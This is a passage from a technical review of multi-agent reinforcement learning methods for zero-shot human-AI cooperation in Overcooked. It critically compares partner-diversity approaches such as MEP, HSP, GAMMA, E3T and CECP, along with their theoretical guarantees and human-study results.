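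Loo and colleagues recorded how often people plated soup, how often they picked up onions and how much they moved. They called a player high or low on a behaviour if the player was at least half a standard deviation above or below the average. If the behaviours followed a bell curve, each of the six groups would contain about 12 people. The table shows how many more or fewer dishes a team served with each group than with players in general.

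| Group of players | XPM-WM cooperator | LIPO cooperator | CoMeDi cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate often | +0.74 | +1.76 | +1.72 |
| Plate rarely | −0.43 | −1.17 | −1.87 |
| Pick up onions often | +1.30 | +1.14 | +0.90 |
| Pick up onions rarely | −1.33 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Move a lot | +0.17 | +1.13 | +0.30 |
| Move little | −0.20 | −0.51 | −0.59 |

The XPM-WM cooperator's score shifts least on average, by 0.70 dishes against 0.97 for CoMeDi and 1.02 for LIPO, but for both onion groups it shifts the most of the three. The table therefore doesn't quite support Loo and colleagues, who conclude that the score shifts least for all six groups and that the cooperator's partners thus cover a variety of human preferences.

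A bigger problem is that every high group scores above average and every low group below it. Each soup needs three onions and a plate, so players on successful teams will pick up more onions and plate more often whatever their preferences. The groups may therefore differ mostly in skill, or in how well a particular game went. Measuring each player's share of the team's actions would separate habit from output better than counts do. A person who does 80 percent of a team's plating has a clear habit whether the team serves three soups or ten. Loo and colleagues also didn't pair people with cooperators trained with MEP or TrajeDi, so the results can't be used to rank the two bonuses.

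### Preferences beyond the score

Every partner in an ordinary self-play population trains for the same score, and a diversity bonus only adds a small reward on top. People don't always play for the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup can be made from three onions or three tomatoes, but fetching tomatoes takes much more walking. All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup. When a person who prefers to use tomatoes starts filling a pot, a cooperator trained with these partners adds onions, and the mixed soup is worthless.

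An entropy bonus is unlikely to produce a tomato cook. At the weight Zhao and colleagues mostly used, the maximum bonus is only about 7 points per episode, so it can't make up for a routine that loses even one 20-point soup.

The paper's own method, Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each partner a hidden reward, which is a weighted sum of kitchen events such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in a pot. The designers list the events and draw a random weight for each, positive or negative. They then train two players together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the real score. The first player joins the pool as a biased partner.

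Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the program also filters out near-duplicates. For each partner $i$ it estimates $\mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k$, the expected number of times that event $k$ happens in an episode. It then builds up a subset $S$ one partner at a time, each time adding the partner that most increases

$$\mathrm{ED}(S)=\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\left|\mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k-\mathrm{EC}^{(j)}_k\right|,$$

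where $c_k$ keeps frequent events from dominating the sum.

Five identical random cooks score zero on this measure, as they do on JSD. Unlike on JSD, two waiting cooks who differ only in which useless button they press also score zero, provided that a useless press isn't on the list of events. But the measure misses some real differences, such as when two cooks carry onions round the ring in opposite directions but have the same event counts. The sum can also be higher when partners sit at the extremes than when they are evenly spread. If four partners can each put between 0 and 10 tomatoes in the pots, two at 0 and two at 10 give a total of 40 over the six pairs, while four evenly spaced partners give about 33.

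The paper proves that any fixed policy is optimal under some hidden reward when its teammate plays for the score. This result is less informative than it sounds because the proof builds the hidden reward from the policy's own action probabilities, so even a cook who presses buttons at random has one. In practice, the list of events determines which preferences the pool contains, and the paper acknowledges that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game.

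### What the preferences added

The final pool had 36 partners, half of them biased and half trained with MEP. The baselines were new implementations of Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi, also with pools of 36. The comparison with MEP is therefore close to a controlled experiment in which biased partners replace half of an MEP pool. The table gives some of the results, with a partner that follows a hand-written script in the second and third rows.

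| Test | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned human model, Counter Circuit, first position (reward) | 95.9 | 108.8 | 60.1 | 107.4 |
| Cook who keeps putting dishes on counters, Counter Circuit (reward) | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Cook who only puts tomatoes in pots, Distant Tomato (reward) | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| People, Many Orders (reward) | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |
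| People who preferred onions, Distant Tomato (reward) | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| People, Distant Tomato (agent's wrong placements) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| People, Distant Tomato (tomatoes correctly added by agent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

MEP did as well as HSP in Counter Circuit with the learned human model, but with the tomato cook, HSP scored more than ten times as much as any baseline. MEP also outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which has no diversity bonus, much less consistently when paired with the scripted cooks than with the human model. Across the ten pairings of script and kitchen, MEP scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in six and lower in four, mostly by less than the standard deviation. The scripts test preferences for the same kinds of events that HSP trains on, so they favour HSP, even though no script matched a policy in its pool.

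The tests with people avoid this problem. The experimenters divided 60 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, among five kitchens, about 12 to each. In a warm-up stage, the volunteers played however they liked and ranked the agents by how much they helped. HSP ranked clearly highest. In the second stage, the volunteers tried to score as high as possible. All four methods scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored significantly higher and more often passed onions over the counter. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, the other agents mostly ignored the middle pot. HSP's agent took 5.64 soups from it per game, compared with 2.03 for MEP's.

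In Distant Tomato, some people preferred onions and others preferred tomatoes. None of the three baseline cooperators ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already had some, which suggests that neither diversity bonus had given them useful practice with a tomato cook. The paper doesn't report how many of the dozen or so players in this kitchen preferred tomatoes.

The MEP half of the pool may also have helped. Agents trained with 36 biased partners and no MEP policies scored worse with the human model in Counter Circuit and about the same in the other two layouts. But these partners were also unfiltered, and leaving out the filter lowered scores by itself. When the pool had 18 MEP policies and 36 unfiltered biased partners, scores fell markedly in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit even though the pool was 50% larger, so adding partners doesn't help if they are duplicates.

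### Filling the gaps between simulated partners

HSP adds preferences that a designer thought of. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses existing partners to generate new ones. Its method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that acts as a description of the player's style, and the other predicts the player's actions from that list. To make a new partner, GAMMA draws a random list and keeps it fixed for a whole episode. The cooperator trains with a new partner each episode.

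The space of possible lists can also be used to map playing styles. Liang and colleagues plot each game as a point in this space and find that a model trained on simulated agents generates partners that cover a larger area than the agents do. They conclude that simulated populations may not cover the range of human players. The imitation model that most studies use as a human proxy covers only part of the recorded human play.

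The map is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much of human play a population covers. It plots the lists in two dimensions using t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve areas or longer distances. The networks also learn to predict actions, so they can separate two players by any habit that helps prediction, including which useless button they press while waiting. As with JSD, a gap on the map could be a missing convention or a harmless difference. Liang and colleagues only hypothesize that people are likely to fall within the span of the generated partners.

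The tests with people are more informative. Eighty people, recruited online, played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and in a new, harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where a soup can use onions or tomatoes and a wrong ingredient can ruin it. In the harder kitchen, a cooperator trained directly with an MEP population scored 64, while one trained with partners that GAMMA generated from an MEP population scored 88. Even MEP, the best of the simulated populations in that kitchen, therefore left substantial room for improvement.

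We can't tell from the scores why the generated partners helped. They may have combined styles in ways that people do, or the cooperator may have benefited from meeting a new partner in every episode instead of the same few. The model can't supply a strategy that its training games lack. The CoMeDi population contained no partners that used tomatoes, so the model trained on it never generated one. Both cooperators based on that population did badly with people in the harder kitchen.

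Recordings of people helped more than any simulated population. In the harder kitchen, the best method without GAMMA trained a cooperator with a plain imitation model of human play. Strouse and colleagues found the opposite in the standard kitchens, where Fictitious Co-Play beat a cooperator trained with an imitation model. Their model learned from only half the data in five recorded games per kitchen, though each game was three times as long as a standard episode. The standard kitchens also offer fewer ways to play. The best results came from a version of GAMMA that learned from simulated games, then from a small set of human games, and drew its partners from the part of the map around the human games. Playing with people, it scored 60 percent higher than the best method without GAMMA in Counter Circuit and 43 percent higher in the harder kitchen. If the simulated populations had already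 covered human play evenly, moving towards the human games should have made little difference.

### Early snapshots as weaker partners

The untrained and half-trained snapshots that serve as weaker partners in Fictitious Co-Play require no extra training, because the agents pass through these stages anyway. Strouse and colleagues also varied the partners' networks, using different widths and giving only some of them memory. Without snapshots, varying the networks raised the cooperator's score with the human proxy from 4.7 dishes to 7.0, still well short of the 10.6 it reached with snapshots. Adding varied networks to the snapshots made no difference.

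In the study with 114 participants, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play cooperator delivered more dishes than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation model of people. Removing the snapshots from training significantly lowered the score with people too. Participants also preferred the full version to the agents trained by other methods. These results are averaged over all participants, so they don't show whether the weaker players gained most, as they should if the snapshots prepare the cooperator for beginners.

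The experiment also removed both kinds of snapshot at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An untrained network chooses almost at random, so a third of the Fictitious Co-Play pool consists of noisy partners even though the method has no entropy bonus. MEP's pool also contains beginner snapshots. Some of the benefit that Strouse and colleagues attribute to varied skill may come from practice with noisy partners.

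### Random, half-trained and inexperienced cooks

A half-trained policy, a human beginner and a cook who chooses uniformly among the six actions may all score badly, but they need different kinds of help.

The random cook has no goals or habits. It has a one in 1,296 chance of making any particular sequence of four moves, such as carrying an onion clockwise from the corner of Coordination Ring to the pots. Its teammate can only do all the work and keep out of its way.

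A half-trained policy earns half its final reward when paired with its own copy, so the pair must be completing whole soups. Two copies of a cook that never plates would earn nothing. A snapshot at this stage can therefore neglect one job entirely only if it divides the work by starting position, so that its copy does that job from the other position. Human beginners, however, can fill pots all game because they don't realise that soup needs a plate.

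People also differ from both in their timing. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move, which agents trained only by self-play don't learn to expect. Their games ran at five steps per second, so a person who stops to think for one second produces five "stay" actions in a row. The random cook's "stay" actions are scattered over the game, and the probability that it produces five in a row from a given step is one in 7,776.

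There is reason to expect human errors to be correlated over time. Suppose a team makes many soups, and a partner has to bring a plate for each. In one population, every partner brings the plate with a probability of one half, independently each time. In another, half the partners always bring it and the rest never do. The population entropy of that decision is 0.693 nats in both, but only in the second can a cooperator infer from one missed plate that it should take over the plating for the rest of the game. MEP's bonus is the same for both populations, so it would not favor the second even if beginners are more like it. JSD would, because it is zero for the first and 0.693 nats for the second.

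There is little direct evidence on whether beginners make errors like this. The best example of a systematic departure from the highest-scoring play is the tomato players in the HSP study, who kept to a slower recipe even when asked to score as high as possible. But their choice reflects a preference for tomatoes rather than a beginner's error.

Liang and colleagues' results indirectly test whether individual people play consistently. Plain imitation blends all the recorded players into one policy, while GAMMA gives each generated partner a style that lasts for a whole game. If individual people are consistent, GAMMA should make better use of the same human recordings than plain imitation does. It scored higher with people in Counter Circuit but not in the harder kitchen, although participants there rated it more favourably. This weakly supports consistency in style generally, not in errors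 specifically.

Beginners also improve as they play, while the partners in a training pool are frozen. If a cooperator decides after a few missed plates that its partner never plates, it has had no practice at noticing when the partner starts. The recordings used to build the usual human proxy help little, because Carroll and colleagues left out games with very low scores.

### How close a partner has to be

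Zhao and colleagues argue that a diverse enough population will cover most human behaviour, and they back this up with a guarantee. It applies if some policy in the population is close to the person's policy, in the following sense. The human policy $\pi_H$ is $\epsilon$-close to a partner $\pi_i$ if, for every action in every state,

$$\left|\frac{\pi_H(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}-1\right|<\epsilon.$$

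The probability of a trajectory contains one factor from the partner for each step. Replacing the partner with the person lowers each factor by less than a fraction $\epsilon$, so after $T$ steps the trajectory keeps more than $(1-\epsilon)^T$ of its probability. As long as rewards are never negative, the same holds for the expected return. Let $C$ be the cooperator's return with the worst partner in the population. Then

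$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)>C(1-\epsilon)^T,$$

where $\pi_A$ is the cooperator. The proof is sound, but an Overcooked episode has 400 steps, and the guarantee shrinks with every one of them.

| $\epsilon$ | Share of $C$ guaranteed over 400 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | about one billionth |

Even if some partner's probabilities are all within 1 percent of the person's, the guarantee is 1.8 percent of $C$, the return with the worst partner. If $C$ is 100 points, the guarantee is less than 2 points, while one soup is worth 20. $C$ may also be low because the pool includes beginners.

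To guarantee 90 percent of $C$, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.00026. If the partner turns clockwise at a corner half the time, the person would have to turn clockwise there between 49.987 and 50.013 percent of the time. Checking this would take about 15 million observations of the same person at the same corner.

A population can't come that close to everyone by being diverse. If people face a single choice between two actions and can take the first with any probability between 0.1 and 0.9, a population needs about 160 policies to have one within 1 percent of every person, and MEP's pool has fifteen. The number needed rises to about 26,000 with two independent choices and about $10^{22}$ with ten.

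Individual noise doesn't solve this. It keeps every action's probability above zero, which the condition requires for any action the person sometimes takes. But a person who always turns clockwise is still not close to a partner who tosses a coin, because the ratio of their probabilities of turning clockwise is 2 and the guarantee needs $\epsilon$ below 1. Harmless differences can also break the guarantee. It fails if a partner sometimes presses "interact" while waiting and the person never does, although a teammate would see no difference between them.

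The cooperator can still score well when the guarantee is weak. If a person's probabilities are all within 1 percent of a partner's, the two can differ on at most one press in 200 on average, or about two per episode. If each difference causes one idle step, the loss in Counter Circuit is under a point, by the earlier estimate of 0.32 points per step. If each loses a whole soup, the total loss is 40 points. The points lost per difference therefore matter much more than the number of differences, and they depend on the game, which the definition of closeness leaves out. For the same reason, a partner can be useful practice without being close to anyone in this sense. A cook who shares a person's direction round the ring but presses different buttons while waiting would prepare the cooperator well for that person.

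Zhao and colleagues did not measure how closely any of their partners resembled a real player. They could have calculated the probability each partner gives to the actions in recorded human games, and compared the best partner with an imitation model. Their evidence that the population prepares a cooperator for people is the cooperator's score when playing with people, which could be high even if none of the partners played like a person.

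## What the cooperator learns from noisy partners

Training partners can teach a cooperator two skills. Partners that make random moves lead it into unusual situations, where it learns to recover. Partners with different conventions teach it to recognise which convention a partner is using and switch to match it. Recovery alone can raise scores with human partners, so a higher score doesn't show that the cooperator has learned to recognise conventions.

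### Recovering and recognising

In the second stage of training, a frozen partner is in effect part of the kitchen. If it takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(b\mid s)$, and the cooperator takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

A noisy partner spreads these probabilities over more states. Suppose a partner with a fixed routine acts at random on 5 percent of its steps. In a 400-step episode it makes 20 random choices, and about 17 of them depart from the routine, since one in six matches it by chance. A departure may leave the partner in the wrong corridor or an onion on an unusual counter. The cooperator then practices in a situation that the routine alone would never produce.

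However, the cooperator can still choose its best action from the current state, because the partner's earlier moves say nothing more about its next one. With several partners $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, the earlier moves can matter. If all the partners are equally likely at the start, the probability that the cooperator is facing partner $k$ is

$$p(k\mid \text{history})\propto\prod_{t}\mu_k(b_t\mid s_t).$$

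A cooperator paired with one of five identical noisy partners can't work out which one it has, so the probability it assigns to each stays at one fifth no matter how long it watches. If the possible partners are instead one that moves clockwise and one that moves anticlockwise, the probabilities change as soon as its partner turns a corner. Training rewards the cooperator for keeping track of which partner it has only if the partners also need different responses.

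The cooperator needs memory to keep track of its partner's convention, unless the state reveals it, as it often does in Overcooked. For example, when two cooks are about to collide in Coordination Ring, their positions show which one has to turn round. But if a soup is ready and the partner is standing idle, the state doesn't show whether the partner is about to fetch a plate or never fetches one.

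Lou (2023) objects in *PECAN* that population methods learn only a common best response to all their partners. The objection is serious for a cooperator without memory, but a cooperator with memory can still treat each partner differently.

A cooperator can raise its average score by learning to recover from mistakes, even if it never learns to recognize which strategy its partner is using. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose half of all people circulate clockwise, half circulate anticlockwise, and everyone makes occasional mistakes.

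| Cooperator | Clockwise partner | Anticlockwise partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only goes clockwise, gets stuck after mistakes | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Only goes clockwise, recovers from mistakes | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Matches the partner's direction, gets stuck after mistakes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Matches the partner's direction, recovers from mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Learning to recover more than doubles the average score here, but the cooperator still scores 50 points lower with anticlockwise partners. A test that separates recognising conventions from recovering after mistakes would therefore use scripted partners that follow each convention reliably, then add random mistakes to their play. The difference in score between conventions shows how well the cooperator recognises them, and the drop in score after mistakes are added shows how well it recovers. A finer test would put the cooperator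 in the same state after different histories and check whether it acts differently.

ZSC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, addresses part of this problem by selecting evaluation partners according to the best response to each one. This makes the test set less likely to consist of partners that all call for the same response.

### The case for noise

Zhao and colleagues compare MEP to domain randomisation, in which engineers train a robot in simulation and randomly vary features such as friction or lighting so that it learns to tolerate the variation. No simulated version has to match the real world exactly. MEP varies the partner instead, and Zhao and colleagues expect this to make the cooperator less "panicked" by abnormal human actions. On this view, it doesn't matter that throwing an onion into a random spot isn't a strategy, or that no partner plays like a person.

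The comparison holds as long as one way of acting works tolerably well across the whole range. A robot can grip a little harder in case an object is slippery, but there is no compromise between going clockwise and going anticlockwise.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, take the case for noise further. Their method, E3T, starts from MEP's objective and splits it in two. Ordinary self-play maximises the reward part, and they point out that a uniformly random policy maximises the entropy part. So they drop the population and build a single partner from the two:

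$$\pi_p=(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e+\epsilon\,\pi_r,$$

where $\pi_e$ is the cooperator's own current policy and $\pi_r$ picks actions uniformly at random. The partner's entropy is at least $\epsilon\ln 6$ in every state, since mixing policies never gives less than the average of their entropies. Training an MEP agent for one kitchen can take over 15 hours on one graphics card, compared with less than an hour for self-play. Yan and colleagues report that E3T trains much more efficiently than the population methods and performs as well or better in Overcooked.

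They also prove a bound on the return lost by training with the noisy partner. The best response to the mixture, when paired with the noise-free $\pi_e$, loses at most $4R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with $\pi_e$ in self-play, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With MEP's discount of 0.99, this bound is $40{,}000\,R_{\max}\epsilon$, while the highest possible return is only $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025, or about one random choice per 400-step episode, so the case for E3T rests on its scores.

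Mixing in random actions doesn't introduce a second convention. In the ten-lever game, if the cooperator has settled on lever 4, its partner pulls lever 4 with probability $1-0.9\epsilon$ and each other lever with probability $0.1\epsilon$, so lever 4 remains the best choice for every $\epsilon$ below 1. In Coordination Ring, random moves can send the partner in the other direction, but seldom for long. At $\epsilon=0.5$, a partner whose own routine always turns it back clockwise has about a 1 in 20,700 chance of carrying an onion anticlockwise for four steps in a row.

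E3T also includes a module for recognising partners. One network summarises the partner's recent states and actions, another predicts the partner's next action, and the cooperator receives the prediction as an input. But in the published algorithm, the training partner's action depends only on the current state, a random guess about the cooperator's move that the program redraws at every step, and chance. Once the current state is known, earlier actions therefore don't help predict the next one. The module can learn what a copy of the cooperator tends to do in each state, but training does not reward it for distinguishing one kind of partner from another.

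Later results still favour E3T. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares it with GAMMA, with a plain best response to a population, and with PACE, which rewards the cooperator for actions that help identify its partner. E3T averaged 548.66 across the kitchens tested, second only to TALENTS, the paper's own method. PACE did about as well as the plain best response, which the paper attributes to the short time available for identifying a partner. So one noisy copy of the cooperator, together with a prediction module, beat training with whole populations. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the module.

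*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) also mixes the cooperator's policy with random behaviour, but biases the random part. The bias can make departures from the routine more systematic. If the random part presses right 45 percent of the time and up 45 percent, the four-step anticlockwise trip becomes about 53 times as likely as with uniform noise. A biased partner can therefore come closer to a different convention, though the bias doesn't guarantee one.

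The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* describes a program that generates partners during training and scores each by how much the results with it vary. This score favours partners that the cooperator can only just handle. For example, if an episode either succeeds with probability $p$ or fails, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when the cooperator always succeeds or always fails. The paper reports that the method performed consistently well against baselines with and without populations in a foraging game, Overcooked and a benchmark with unfamiliar kitchens.

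A cooperator can even learn a form of recognition from noisy partners if the noise level differs between them. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) simulates competence in one experiment by making partners act at random between 5 and 95 percent of the time. The cooperator should rely on a partner that rarely acts at random and do most of the work itself with one that usually does, so it has a reason to find out which it has. It learns to recognise reliability this way, but not convention or division of labour. The same paper also uses partners that vary in their speed at each job. One might place an ingredient every four steps but serve every two, for instance, and the cooperator can gain by taking over the slower job.

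### How MEP chooses partners for the cooperator

MEP doesn't train its cooperator equally with every partner. Zhao and colleagues worry that a cooperator that maximises its average return will exploit the easy partners and neglect the difficult ones. They therefore use prioritised sampling, which ranks the partners by the cooperator's current return with each and picks the difficult ones more often. With 15 partners, the hardest has rank 15 and the easiest rank 1, and partner $i$ is chosen with probability

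$$p_i=\frac{r_i^{\,3}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,3}}.$$

They set the exponent, which controls the strength of the prioritisation, to 3. If the program always picked the hardest partner, the cooperator would maximise its worst return instead of its average. They prove that this version improves the worst return up to a local maximum. In practice they use ranks, because ranks are more stable than returns.

By this formula, the five hardest partners take up 79 percent of training and the five easiest take up 1.6 percent. MEP's pool contains five beginner snapshots, which are probably the hardest partners for much of training. If so, the cooperator spends nearly 80 percent of its episodes with partners that have barely learned to play, and it would get a lot of practice with noisy partners even without the entropy bonus.

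Prioritised sampling can also help with conventions. If the cooperator only goes clockwise and fails with a skilled anticlockwise partner, that partner moves up the ranking and is sampled more often. This only works if the pool contains such a partner. The ranking also does not lower the priority of partners with whom no cooperator could do well. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, a nearly random partner earns little whatever the cooperator does, yet it would remain near the top. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' variance score would rank it low.

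### MEP's scores with the proxy and with people

Zhao and colleagues paired each cooperator with the human proxy for 400-step episodes and averaged over five random seeds. MEP outperformed five other methods in all five layouts:

- self-play
- population-based training (PBT), in which agents train together and better agents replace weaker ones
- Fictitious Co-Play
- TrajeDi
- a version of MEP trained on the original population diversity sum

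Fictitious Co-Play had ten agents to MEP's five, and its scores were worse when it had only five.

Zhao and colleagues then removed one part of MEP at a time. Performance fell when they set the weight of the entropy bonus to zero, and also when they chose partners uniformly instead of by difficulty. They conclude that the best performance requires both the bonus and choosing partners by difficulty.

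Removing the bonus while keeping the snapshots and prioritised sampling is a reasonable test of whether the bonus helps, but it can't show why. The bonus may simultaneously change the noise within partners, the differences between them and their skill. At the weights Zhao and colleagues used, partners scored lower in self-play than they did without the bonus in four of the five layouts. The cooperator may therefore have gained from meeting weaker partners rather than different strategies.

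A better control would add random actions to the population trained without the bonus until its individual entropy and self-play score matched those of the MEP population. If a cooperator trained with this noisier population did as well as MEP's, noise and lower skill would be enough to explain the gain. If it did worse, the differences between MEP's partners would be a more likely cause.

The human proxy also limits what the ablation can show, because a cooperator can do well if it suits the proxy's single policy, even if it cannot recognise any other. Noisy training also prepares the cooperator for disturbances like the random moves the proxy makes when it gets stuck.

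Zhao and colleagues tested MEP with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Averaged over the five layouts, MEP outperformed Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi, and its teams scored about as well as pairs of people. It also outperformed self-play and PBT, but the scores for those two methods came from Carroll and colleagues' study two years earlier.

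Zhao and colleagues consider the old scores compatible because they followed the same procedure and each participant played with only one agent. That design lets researchers add new agents later, but a comparison then depends on the two groups of players being alike, and separately recruited groups may differ in skill or experience. The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi is more reliable because all three tests belong to the same study. The paper doesn't say how many people took part.

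In Zhao and colleagues' video of cooperators playing with people, the MEP cooperator got stuck less often in Forced Coordination than those trained with self-play or PBT. In Asymmetric Advantages, it filled pots and delivered soup when the person was busy, while the other two only filled pots. In Coordination Ring, it delivered soup in either direction "depending on where its human partner stands".

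These adaptations are useful and go beyond recovering from mistakes, but the cooperator could make all of them using only the current state. The network settings in the paper include convolutional and ordinary hidden layers but no recurrent layer, which would provide memory. So the cooperator was probably responding to where the person stood and which jobs were undone, not to what it had learned about that person. This strengthens the case for noise, since a cooperator that has practised in enough states can look adaptive without identifying its partner.

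### Testing recognition without noise

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) comes close to the separating test described earlier. The workshop version compared two cooperators, one trained with a population of self-play agents and the other with the same agents taking random actions at various rates. The paper calls the noisy version Fictitious Co-Play, though it uses random actions in place of the usual snapshots. The test partners either followed one fixed convention or could adapt to some of the conventions.

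The table gives each cooperator's score as a percentage of the best score possible with its partners, averaged over three seeds. In the matrix game, two players repeatedly try to choose matching actions. The rendezvous game is the landmark task that Charakorn and colleagues used to test LIPO.

| Game | Fixed partners, trained without noise | Fixed partners, trained with noise | Adaptive partners, trained without noise | Adaptive partners, trained with noise |
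|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, equal rewards | 77.5 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 72.8 |
| Matrix, unequal rewards | 47.8 | 47.3 | 65.4 | 64.4 |
| Rendezvous, equal rewards | 98.7 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Rendezvous, unequal rewards | 92.6 | 94.4 | 78.5 | 74.2 |

Noise lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a small amount. The large losses were in the matrix game with equal rewards. A wrong choice in a matrix game doesn't put the players in a bad position for the next round, so they have nothing to recover from, and noise only makes the partner's convention harder to identify. If there are eight conventions, a noise-free partner's first action always identifies its convention, but the first action of a partner that acts at random half the time does so correctly only 56 percent of the time. Noise has little opportunity to help in these games, unlike in a kitchen with narrow corridors,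 but they show that practice with noisy partners doesn't by itself teach the cooperator to recognize a partner's convention.

The full version of *ConventionPlay* tests cooperators with memory that were trained with ordinary MEP, LIPO and Fictitious Co-Play populations. The next table shows their scores, as a percentage of the maximum, when each partner keeps to one convention and all conventions are worth the same. The number of agents or snapshots in each training pool is in brackets. In Task-Relay, two players build an object by one of five methods, passing it back and forth and changing tools.

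| Task | Fictitious Co-Play | LIPO | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game, 8 conventions | 95.2 (40) | 95.6 (20) | 69.4 (20) |
| Rendezvous, 6 landmarks | 89.4 (30) | 90.6 (12) | 52.1 (12) |
| Task-Relay, 5 methods | 90.0 (30) | 74.1 (5) | 78.9 (10) |

The matrix game lasts 20 rounds, and the cooperator can see its partner's last three actions. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner would match in 19.125 rounds on average, or 95.6 percent. LIPO's cooperator reaches that score, and Fictitious Co-Play's almost does. An agent that could follow only six of the eight conventions and always failed with the other two would score 71.9 percent, so MEP's score of 69.4 percent suggests that its cooperator could follow slightly fewer than six.

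MEP and LIPO had equally large populations in the matrix and rendezvous games, so population size doesn't explain the gap. MEP's partners may have missed some conventions, or their noise may have kept the cooperator from learning to follow them. The scores are consistent with both explanations. In Task-Relay, MEP did slightly better than LIPO, but it had twice as many partners. These results are evidence against relying on an entropy bonus to teach recognition, though the tests didn't include Overcooked or human partners.

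### Cross-Environment Co-Play

An agent can practice in many situations without noisy partners. In 2025, Jha and colleagues presented Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which trains one self-play agent across many generated kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough for the agent to work well with people, even though it had only played with itself.

Zhang and colleagues combine CEC with a partner population in their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). In a foraging game, two agents move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward if they both stand on the same one. CEC coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners, because varied environments had not prepared it for a partner with a different convention. When both the goal locations and the partner were new, CEC earned about half as much reward as CECP.

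They also measured the JSD of four partner populations in Overcooked, each with eight agents. They computed the JSD of the agents' action probabilities in every state from a pool of self-play games, then averaged over the states. The number in brackets is the JSD of the two most similar agents.

| Layout | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.387 (0.151) |
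| Coordination Ring | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.245 (0.089) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| Cramped Room | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.222 (0.093) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.308 (0.127) |
| All layouts | 0.336 (0.005) | 0.309 (0.067) | 0.429 (0.079) | 0.299 (0.089) |

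MEP's population has a JSD only 9 percent higher than that of Fictitious Co-Play, which has no diversity bonus. In Forced Coordination, MEP's JSD is lower than Fictitious Co-Play's, and two of MEP's eight agents are almost identical.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of MEP's population entropy is noise. Subtracting the table's JSD values from the entropies that Zhao and colleagues reported at their chosen weights leaves the individual noise, which is about 51 percent of the total in Coordination Ring, 86 percent in Forced Coordination and 68 percent in each of the other three layouts. These percentages could be well off because they combine results from separately trained populations of different sizes, but they suggest that noise makes up at least half of the entropy.

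In the test with people, 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each played one 200-step game with each of six cooperators, in random order. The six were CEC, PACE and the four whose partners appear in the table. CECP's cooperator scored significantly higher than all the others. Participants also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

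Over all layouts, CECP's partners have about the same JSD as those of Fictitious Co-Play, and in the two layouts that people played, they have the lowest JSD of the four populations. Training a better cooperator therefore doesn't require more divergence between partners. But the result doesn't show that divergence is useless, because unlike the other population methods, CECP trains across thousands of kitchens, and its cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate the partner's move. Removing the prediction module clearly lowered CECP's scores in cross-play. A fair test of partner diversity would change only the partners and keep the kitchens and the module the same.

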